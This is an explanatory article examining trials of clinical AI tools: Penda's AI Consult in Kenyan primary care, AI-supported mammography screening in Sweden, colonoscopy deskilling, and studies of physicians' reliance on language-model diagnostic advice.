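Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. Chance could explain this difference, and about six in ten patients did not respond. Patients' reports may also be a poor guide to the quality of treatment. Those who the physicians judged had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate medication (7.9% compared with 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

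### The randomised trial

A trial designed to measure patient outcomes began four days after the rollout study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026, under the title *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial's design or analysis. Two of the paper's authors hold stock options in Penda.

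The trial randomised clinical officers instead of patients, because an officer who had learned something from the tool would still know it when treating the next patient. It assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same records system without it, and enrolled 9,691 of their patients at 16 clinics. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians, who did not know which group a patient belonged to, then decided whether treatment had failed. Failure meant the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a delayed referral or death.

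Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI Consult group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means lower odds of failure with the tool, but this interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that the tool reduced failures. The plausible effects ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

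The notes improved with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the adjusted odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But the trial found no clear difference in several decisions, including antibiotics for patients with a fever, malaria drugs, new diagnoses of high blood pressure and referrals of malnourished children. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient, while the model cost 4 cents per patient to run.

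### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw figures slightly favour the control group, with an odds ratio of about 1.08, while the adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. This can happen when the two groups draw their patients from different clinics in different proportions. In the following invented example, the tool reduces failures at both clinics:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
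|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 40 failures in 1,000 patients (4%) | 90 in 3,000 (3%) |
| Clinic B | 30 failures in 3,000 patients (1%) | 8 in 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both clinics | 70 in 4,000 (1.75%) | 98 in 4,000 (2.45%) |

The tool looks harmful overall because most of its patients came from Clinic A, where failures are more common whoever treats the patient. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

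In the real trial, the split of patients between the two groups varied widely by clinic. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI Consult group and 401 to the control group, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. The statistical model allowed each clinic and each officer a different underlying failure rate, so it relied less on comparisons between clinics such as Zimmerman and Pipeline. If failures were more common at the clinics that supplied more of the AI Consult patients, this adjustment would move the ratio from above 1 to below 1. A few officers with unusually many failures could have a similar effect.

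The 23% decrease in treatment failures reported by Michigan Public is a reduction in adjusted odds, and it was not statistically significant. The actual number of failures was higher with AI Consult. The adjusted result is a better guide than the raw count, but it does not show that the tool reduced failures. The estimates favoured AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because the statistical model that produced them pulls each clinic's result towards the overall average.

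### Why better decisions may not show after 14 days

The trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Its designers planned for treatment failures to halve, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

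Most patients in primary care also get better whatever the officer does. Alastair Denniston, another of the authors, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many common conditions clear up without much treatment, so better reasoning may change outcomes only slightly. The rollout study implies about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If one in 50 of those errors would have led to a treatment failure within two weeks, the tool would prevent one or two failures per 1,000 visits, far too few for this trial to detect. Two weeks is also too short to see the benefit of finding high blood pressure, and may be too short to see the benefit of finding a baby's heart defect.

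Conditions in the trial may have made a benefit from the tool harder to detect. Penda already audited its officers and gave them feedback, so care in the control group was probably better than at many Kenyan clinics. Some control officers had probably used the first version, which had been available throughout the network, and may have kept what they learned. The trial also added no incentives to follow the advice, although in the rollout study most of the effect appeared after Penda began to coach officers.

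The notes may have improved more than the care did. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and the physicians in both studies judged care from those notes. If an officer asks about chest pain but doesn't record the answer, a reviewer may count an error, and a reminder to write it down removes the error without changing anything for the patient.

In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested for such a gap at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patients, and later assessed both versions of each plan. The researchers properly randomised the order of the versions for 491 patients, so that the physician could not tell which had been revised.

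The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and overwhelmingly described the model's comments as helpful. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. But the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests gave mixed results. With the model's help, the health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative but more such tests for urinary infections and anaemia, and they did not detect significantly more cases of the three conditions. Someone who reads only the notes can tell whether a plan fits the notes, but not whether the health worker missed something when examining the patient.

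This is a reason to give less weight to the better ratings in Nairobi, but not to dismiss them. The Nigerian health workers had narrower training than Kenyan clinical officers, used a prototype and knew that a physician would treat every patient. The on-site physicians had also spoken to the patients separately and could order tests, so their plans differed from the health workers' partly because they had different information.

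### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

An accurate tool doesn't help if officers ignore its advice. The trial's panel assessed both the advice and the officers' responses in 1,000 outputs that had come with red alerts. It rated 494 outputs as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases (19.5%), partly in 573 (57.3%) and not at all in 232 (23.2%). The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%).

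Most of those 716 unjustified responses must have been under-reliance. Only 82 outputs fell short of "mostly safe and appropriate", so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to good advice, and an officer can hardly be at fault for following good advice in full. At least 289 of the unjustified responses must have been cases of partial following, because that many would remain even if the panel had faulted every officer who followed an alert fully or not at all.

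Officers under-relied on between 16% and 25% of the good alerts if only refusals count, and on at least 79% if partial following counts too. Partial following is hard to classify because an alert might recommend a test, a different drug and a follow-up visit, and an officer who does only two of these may have neglected the important one or sensibly skipped the unimportant one.

The clinicians who dismissed Epic's sepsis alerts had a better reason, since only about one alert in eight at Michigan was correct. Still, advice can be "safe and appropriate" without being necessary. Njeri told Michigan Public that she found about half of the tool's recommendations helpful and that the rest were seldom wrong, which suggests that ignoring some good alerts does little harm. Officers also know things that the panel could not learn from a note. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one officer complained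 of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after documenting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

The sample also limits what the audit can show about over-reliance. A red alert appears only when the model flags a problem with something the officer has entered, so an officer who carries on as before is not following the advice. Over-reliance is easier with a green tick, which may reassure an officer whose plan is wrong, but the audit included no green results. In the rollout study, the reviewing physicians found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the last diagnosis check was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the last treatment check was green. Those figures include visits handled by officers who could not see the colours, so they measure the tool's misses rather than officers' reliance on it. The audit also left out yellow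 alerts, which officers could leave unopened.

The review of the first version found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the 1,469 visits. Officers adopted at least part of the harmful advice in 67 of those visits (58%) but acted on only 22% of beneficial advice, which suggests that they were not simply resisting advice. Harmful advice may be easier to follow because it often requires no change. Most of the 37 cases that reviewers rated most serious were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's note. Officers might have done the same without the tool. Experiments that plant errors in a model's advice test over-reliance more cleanly.

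Coaching can reduce under-reliance, as the rollout study showed, but it also risks rewarding officers for changes that don't improve care. Penda measured officers by how often they cleared red alerts, and GPT-4o determined whether an alert had cleared. An officer can improve that score by treating patients better, by writing more complete notes or by following a mistaken alert.

### What the patients knew

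In the rollout study, patients agreed to Penda's general consent form, which covered follow-up calls and research on their records with identifying details removed. The ethics committee required no separate consent, on the grounds that the research did not change the care patients would have received anyway. The form determined whose records the researchers could analyse, but gave patients no choice about whether the officer used AI Consult.

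Patients, or the guardians of children, gave written consent to join the trial before the consultation, and the researchers told them that an electronic tool incorporating AI would assist clinicians. Of the 10,913 eligible patients, 322 declined. The researchers did not tell patients which group they were in, so patients did not know whether their own clinician had help from AI. None of them saw the tool's interface. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool fell outside its remit, so patients depended on Penda, the researchers and the ethics committees to check that it was safe.

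Among 826 patients who completed a satisfaction survey, the median score was 4 out of 5 in both groups, and 95% thought the consultation was the right length. This supports the claim that patients were about as satisfied with consultations that used the tool, when they didn't know whether their officer was using it. The survey could not show how they would have felt on learning that the officer had dismissed a red alert about their treatment. The University of Birmingham quotes Denniston as saying that AI can be integrated "without undermining patient trust", which is a broader claim than the survey supports.

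Penda made this kind of disclosure less likely by running the check before the officer explains the plan. This timing spares her from having to correct herself in front of the patient. The patient hears only the final plan, whether she changed a prescription because of an alert or overrode the alert.

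## AI in breast cancer screening

In the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), researchers in southwest Sweden decided how radiologists and software would divide the work before testing the arrangement on about 106,000 women. Penda, by contrast, worked out much of how its officers should use AI Consult after they had started using it.

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each examination, as is standard in European programmes. If they suspect cancer, the clinic recalls the woman for further tests. The second reader finds some cancers that the first misses, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

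### How the software divided the reading

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, reports a study in which a radiographer took the images and the hospital's image archive then randomly assigned the examination to AI-supported reading or standard double reading. In the AI group, a neural network called Transpara gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

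For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Radiologists could see the overall score from the start, but they first read the images without the marks, then turned the marks on. The software flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, and the researchers told radiologists to recall women with flagged examinations unless the finding was obviously false.

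Radiologists made every recall decision, so they were both operators and executors. The software, rather than a radiologist, determined which women would have a second reader by applying a cut-off the researchers had set. As a result, about 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the scores sorted those in the AI group:

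| Risk score | Radiologists | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

Radiologists had to read about 5,000 examinations in the lowest-scoring group to find one cancer, compared with 14 in the highest-scoring group. The table leaves out any cancers the radiologists missed, and they knew the scores when they read the images. Lång and colleagues showed them the scores deliberately, hoping that a low score would make them less likely to recall a healthy woman and a high score would make them less likely to dismiss a cancer.

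The AI group needed 44.3% fewer readings in the interim analysis. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work at 50 examinations an hour, though they did not measure the time. The Royal College of Radiologists, in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, warned that a similar British trial would not solve the immediate shortage of radiologists.

### What the full trial found

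*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers that radiologists found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added those diagnosed later.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
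| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of that result if no further screening is due. Some were visible on the mammogram but the readers missed them, while others grew afterwards. Interval cancers generally have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening, so their number is a better test of a screening programme than the number of cancers it finds.

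The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, or about 82 compared with 93. Chance could easily explain this difference, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so. This is good evidence that a programme can cut its reading by almost half without many more interval cancers, but much weaker evidence that the software reduces them.

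Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, which was 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the other group. The AI group's higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening and little from the 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers.

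Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Part of that difference may be chance. The rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found later or would never have harmed the woman. Finding a harmless cancer, called overdiagnosis, exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. If all 65 were harmless, sensitivity for the remaining cancers would be about 77%.

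The types of cancer found give some indication of whether the extra cancers are overdiagnosis. Hernström and colleagues report 53 more invasive cancers in the AI group and 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue. Low-grade in situ cancers are the most likely to be harmless, and each group had only three low-grade cancers of the most common in situ type. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel says the extra cancers suggest a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, because most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. However, an invasive cancer that would never have caused harm would probably have the same features. The next screening round will be more informative, because the AI group should then have fewer advanced cancers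 if the software found dangerous ones early.

The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, makes a similar point about long-term outcomes in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). The trial also tested the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

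### Checking a mark against the image

A radiologist can check this software more easily than a doctor can check a sepsis score. When a sepsis alert appears, the doctor may have to order tests and wait for the results. When Transpara marks part of a mammogram, the radiologist can look at the same part of the same image. In one MASAI examination, the software circled a small mass with spiky edges, which turned out to be a 5 mm cancer. The mark showed her where to look, though like a heat map it did not show why the model had responded. (US law treats image-reading software as a medical device even when a clinician can check it this way.)

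Radiologists in the trial looked at the images before deciding whom to recall. In the interim analysis, the software gave its highest-risk flag to 490 examinations. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 of them (72%) had cancer. If they had recalled all 490, the share with cancer would have been at least 28%. Some of the women they didn't recall may also have had cancer.

When the software misses a cancer, there is no mark to check. The radiologist has to search the whole image, as she would without the software, but she now has a reason to expect to find nothing. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham tracked the eye movements of ten readers as they assessed 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, again with it. For cancers the software had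 missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. With AI, they also looked at these images slightly less often and for slightly less time.

False marks did not have the same effect. With AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that had false marks, up from 21% without it. The marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them before. The software was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than in ordinary screening, so these effects would not be the same size in a clinic.

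The direction of the effect still matters for a procedure like MASAI's. In earlier studies, the same software version gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers. In MASAI, each of the other 55% would go to a single radiologist who could see the lower score. A newer version may not help. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the newer version gave a score of 10 to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers. Many interval cancers may not have been visible to any reader at the time of screening.

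### Wrong suggestions and differences between readers

A wrong AI suggestion can mislead a radiologist even when the radiologist can see the image. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

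| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these rates applied to the 40 later mammograms, inexperienced radiologists would have rated about 62% correctly and very experienced ones about 71%. A radiologist who copied every suggestion from the system would have rated 70% correctly, more than the inexperienced radiologists and almost as many as the very experienced ones.

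These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they do not show how well the same radiologists would have done without any suggestion. The task also differed from the one in MASAI, because a BI-RADS suggestion applies to a whole examination and gives the radiologist no spot to check. The suggestion appeared with the images, whereas MASAI's radiologists formed a first impression before they switched on the marks. A rating can also be one category too high or too low without changing whether the woman needs more tests.

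Experience helped readers resist bad advice in this experiment, but studies disagree about who gains most from AI overall. In *Mammography-based artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection, diagnosis, and BI-RADS categorization*, the average area under the curve for ten readers rose slightly with AI, from 0.870 to 0.888, and senior radiologists improved the most. The researchers suggest that senior radiologists were better at judging which of the software's findings were real. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, found that agreement between readers rose most among junior residents and that experts saved little time. *Comparative analysis of diagnostic performance in mammography* reports that two trainees found more cancers with AI but remained less accurate than two general radiologists.

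These studies measured different things on very few readers, so they may not conflict. Junior readers have more room to improve but are less able to recognise a mistake. Agreement is a particularly poor measure of benefit, because readers who all copy the same wrong suggestion agree perfectly. In MASAI, 14 of the 16 radiologists had read mammograms for more than five years, so a clinic with newer staff could not assume that one of them using the software would match two readers.

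### Colonoscopy and loss of skill

A radiologist who is good at checking the software's marks might become worse at it after years of relying on them. The best-known evidence for this loss of skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI tools mark possible growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4%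 (145 of 648). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

This was an observational study, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why doctors had referred 37% of the patients or how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy barely changed.

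The colonoscopies done with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, no better than the 28.4% before the tool was introduced. If the doctors had only lost some unaided skill, the tool should have made up for it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had become worse at working without it. But detection would also have fallen both with and without AI, as it did here, if the later patients had fewer adenomas.

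In a 2025 letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues argue that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the task, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this safe if hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry more about trainees, who may learn to look for the software's marks instead of for growths. In reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for trials designed to test the effect.

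The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a longer study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and found no decline in their detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. The research team included developers of the software. The editorial also says, wrongly, that the Polish decline was greatest among less experienced doctors. The Polish study included only experienced doctors.

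The same concern applies to MASAI, because its radiologists read for both groups. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group's examinations to read. If working with the software had made them worse at reading without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the control group, and the software would have looked better than it was. There is little sign of this, since they found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the control group, about the same rate as the programme had recorded before the trial.

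### What the women were told

The Swedish programme mentioned the trial in its invitation letters and text reminders, which linked to a website with details in Swedish and English. Women could decline to take part at their appointment and have two radiologists read their images without AI. Only 172 of 106,106 women declined. The ethics authority did not require written consent.

So the women had a real choice about the software, which Penda's patients in Nairobi did not have outside the trial there. But a woman who never read the letter also counted as taking part, so the low number of refusals does not show that the others approved of the software. The trial also did not tell women which group they were in, so those who were recalled could not tell whether software had scored their images, and those with a clear result could not tell whether one or two radiologists had read theirs.

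The British trial EDITH, which plans to include 660,000 women, uses a similar opt-out. The University of Warwick's *Information for the public* tells women they can refuse by phone or email, when they book, or at the appointment. Women invited to join a randomised trial of AI in Norway's national screening programme must instead give written consent before they take part, according to the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Consent to study participation AIMS Norway*.

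## Trials of physicians who consult a language model

A physician who asks a language model for a diagnosis gets several paragraphs of fluent prose, which she has to check against the patient's history and her own knowledge of the disease, whereas a radiologist can compare a mark on a mammogram with the tissue beneath it. Researchers have tested how well physicians check this prose in randomised trials, mostly with vignettes, which are written summaries of a patient's history, examination and test results. Vignettes let researchers give every physician the same case and compare each answer with a known diagnosis.

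### Two trials with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2023 in which 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six case vignettes. All of them could use ordinary references, such as Google and the online medical handbook UpToDate, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4 through ChatGPT. The cases described real patients and were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

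For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each one, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The graders did not know which physicians had used GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. After adjustment, the physicians with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is consistent with a modest benefit or a small loss.

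The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the cases without a physician, and its median score was 92%. This was 16 points higher than the score of physicians who worked without the model, but the confidence interval is wide (2 to 30 points) and GPT-4 ran through the six cases only three times.

The marking scheme may explain part of this gap. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), who reused the cases and the scheme in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, report that only four of the 19 available points were for the final diagnosis and next steps. The other 15 were for plausible alternatives and the evidence for and against them, and graders gave no points for a missing answer. A physician who recognised the disease but wrote little about the alternatives therefore lost points, while GPT-4 could complete every answer in seconds.

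Even so, the physicians with GPT-4 could have scored far higher by copying the answers it gave to the researchers' prompt. It is unclear why they didn't. Nine of the 25 had used ChatGPT at most once before, and the researchers suggested that training in writing prompts might help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, notes that the trial did not test whether inexperience with the tool was the cause, nor did it test other explanations, such as physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

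A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025), studied decisions about what to do for a patient rather than diagnosis. The trial gave 92 physicians five cases, and those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (2.7 to 10.2), according to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, so some of the benefit may have come from extra thought. The review suggests that the two trials' results may have differed because the tasks, the available information or the scoring differed.

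### Where models stand now

GPT-4 is an old model, so its scores in these trials are a poor guide to what current models can do. On 22 October 2026, *Science* published a test in which Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) had to gather information step by step instead of receiving a complete summary. Dominic King, who heads Microsoft AI's health unit, said of the weakness of older tests, "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary" (Lapid, 2026, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*).

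*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a case, for example that a 52-year-old man in Argentina has a fever and respiratory failure, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper holds the full case file and releases a finding only when specifically asked for it. Another model, the Judge, compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. The researchers also estimate the cost of the visits and tests.

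MAI-DxO uses a single language model to play all five members of a panel of physicians. One keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, another picks tests that would distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. In the 2025 version, the panel mainly saved money when it ran on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. Compared with o3 on its own, it cut the estimated cost per case from $7,850 to $2,397 and raised the share of correct diagnoses from 78.6% to 79.9%. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, diagnosed 49.3% of cases correctly on its own.

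ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) report the results in *Science*:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% with reference materials, 22% without |
| 325 emergency department cases | 80.3% | 46.8% |

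Microsoft announced these results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). It designed both the system and the test, and the test is easier than a clinic in some ways. The Gatekeeper answers from a file that clinicians have already assembled, while a real patient may forget a symptom or describe it badly. In the 2025 version, if someone ordered a test that the published case didn't mention, the Gatekeeper invented a result that fitted the rest of the case. Nori and colleagues introduced this because the reply "Not Available" had revealed which requests led away from the diagnosis. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses and flagged only eight as possible problems. Even so, results that a model writes to fit the case probably mislead less often than real ones.

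All of the journal's cases also end in a diagnosis, so they can't show how often the system would order a biopsy for someone with a virus that would clear up on its own. EconoTimes notes that the physicians worked individually, without specialist teams, and that the test did not measure patients' outcomes. Reference materials alone raised the physicians' score on the difficult cases from 22% to 36%, and advice from a specialist colleague might have raised it further.

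The gap between the model and physicians was smaller on real emergency cases. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested an OpenAI reasoning model on the cases of patients the hospital had already treated. They graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model was right or nearly right in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians.

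Arya Rao and colleagues found that language models named the final diagnosis accurately but were worse at differential diagnosis, or listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms (HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026)). Physicians rely on that list most before test results are back, so models may be weaker at the start of a case than at the end.

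### When the advice is wrong

For difficult cases with good notes, the best systems are now more accurate than a generalist physician working alone. The systems still make mistakes, and a patient's safety then depends on whether the physician notices. The audit of red alerts at Penda could not measure well how often physicians notice, because few alerts contained bad advice. Qazi and colleagues measured this directly in a trial that planted errors in a model's advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, *NEJM AI*).

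Researchers recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included practice in evaluating their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six vignettes and could consult GPT-4o's advice or ignore it. Half received the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted a serious error into the advice on three of the six vignettes. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

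Physicians who received only sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians who received flawed advice also listed the correct diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases compared with 90.5%.

These averages cover all six cases, so they understate the effect of a wrong suggestion. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both had sound advice, the physicians with flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first only about 62% of the time on the other three. If the errors also had no effect on the 30% who never consulted the model, those who did consult it were right only about half the time when its advice was wrong, despite 20 hours of training.

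The trial compared flawed advice with correct advice, not with no advice. On the three flawed cases, correct advice may have helped the control group do better than they would have unaided. The 14-point difference may therefore include both the harm from wrong advice and the loss of help from correct advice. A third group working without a model would have separated the two effects.

Errors were also much more common in the trial than a hospital would tolerate. A physician who notices one mistake may check the next answer more carefully. If the model is wrong only once in 50 cases, she gets fewer reminders to check, and each error may be more likely to reach the patient.

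### Confidence signals

A year later, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make physicians more selective. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the vignettes again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, as a baseline for their expectations, and a rating of the advice for each case, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average across three language models from different families.

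Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (1.4 to 13.9) than physicians who saw only the advice. This difference is an average over sound and flawed cases. The most likely explanation is that physicians with the signals caught more errors, but the average does not establish this or show whether they also rejected more good advice.

The difference matters because half the advice in the trial was wrong, which is far more than in a clinic. Each of these invented patterns would produce the reported average:

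| Change on sound cases | Change on flawed cases | Average change if half the advice is wrong | Average change if 5% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | +10.2 points | +7.6 points | +5.3 points |
| None | +15.2 points | +7.6 points | +0.8 points |
| −5 points | +20.2 points | +7.6 points | −3.7 points |

If the signals made physicians even slightly too suspicious of good advice, they could lower scores in a clinic even if they raised them in the trial. But they could also have helped in cases where the advice was sound, because a green light, unlike a general warning to be careful, might persuade a sceptical physician to accept advice she would otherwise have dismissed.

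The planted errors may have been unusually easy for the other models to detect. The researchers wrote them, so a different model could often have solved the case correctly and exposed the error. A model's own mistakes are more likely in cases that are hard for every model, and if all three models agree with a mistake, the physician sees a green light beside it.

### Who should give an opinion first

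Another way to protect a physician's judgement is to ask for it before she sees the model's answer, as the MASAI radiologists read each mammogram before they switched on the AI's marks. Everett and colleagues tested both orders, physician first and model first, with 70 physicians. They gave GPT-4 detailed instructions to produce its own analysis of the case, list where that analysis matched the physician's and where it differed, and comment on each diagnosis.

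| Who assessed the case | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Physician with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then the model | 82% |
| Model first, then the physician | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% (90% in the paper's abstract) |

Overall scores differed by three points between physicians who saw the model's answer first and those who saw it later, a difference that chance could explain (−1.7 to 7.6). The trial was too small to reliably detect differences below about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which affect patients most, physicians who saw the model's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

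The 75% comes from the answers physicians in the "physician first" group gave before they saw the model's. Some of their later improvement may therefore have come from taking a second look at the case. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

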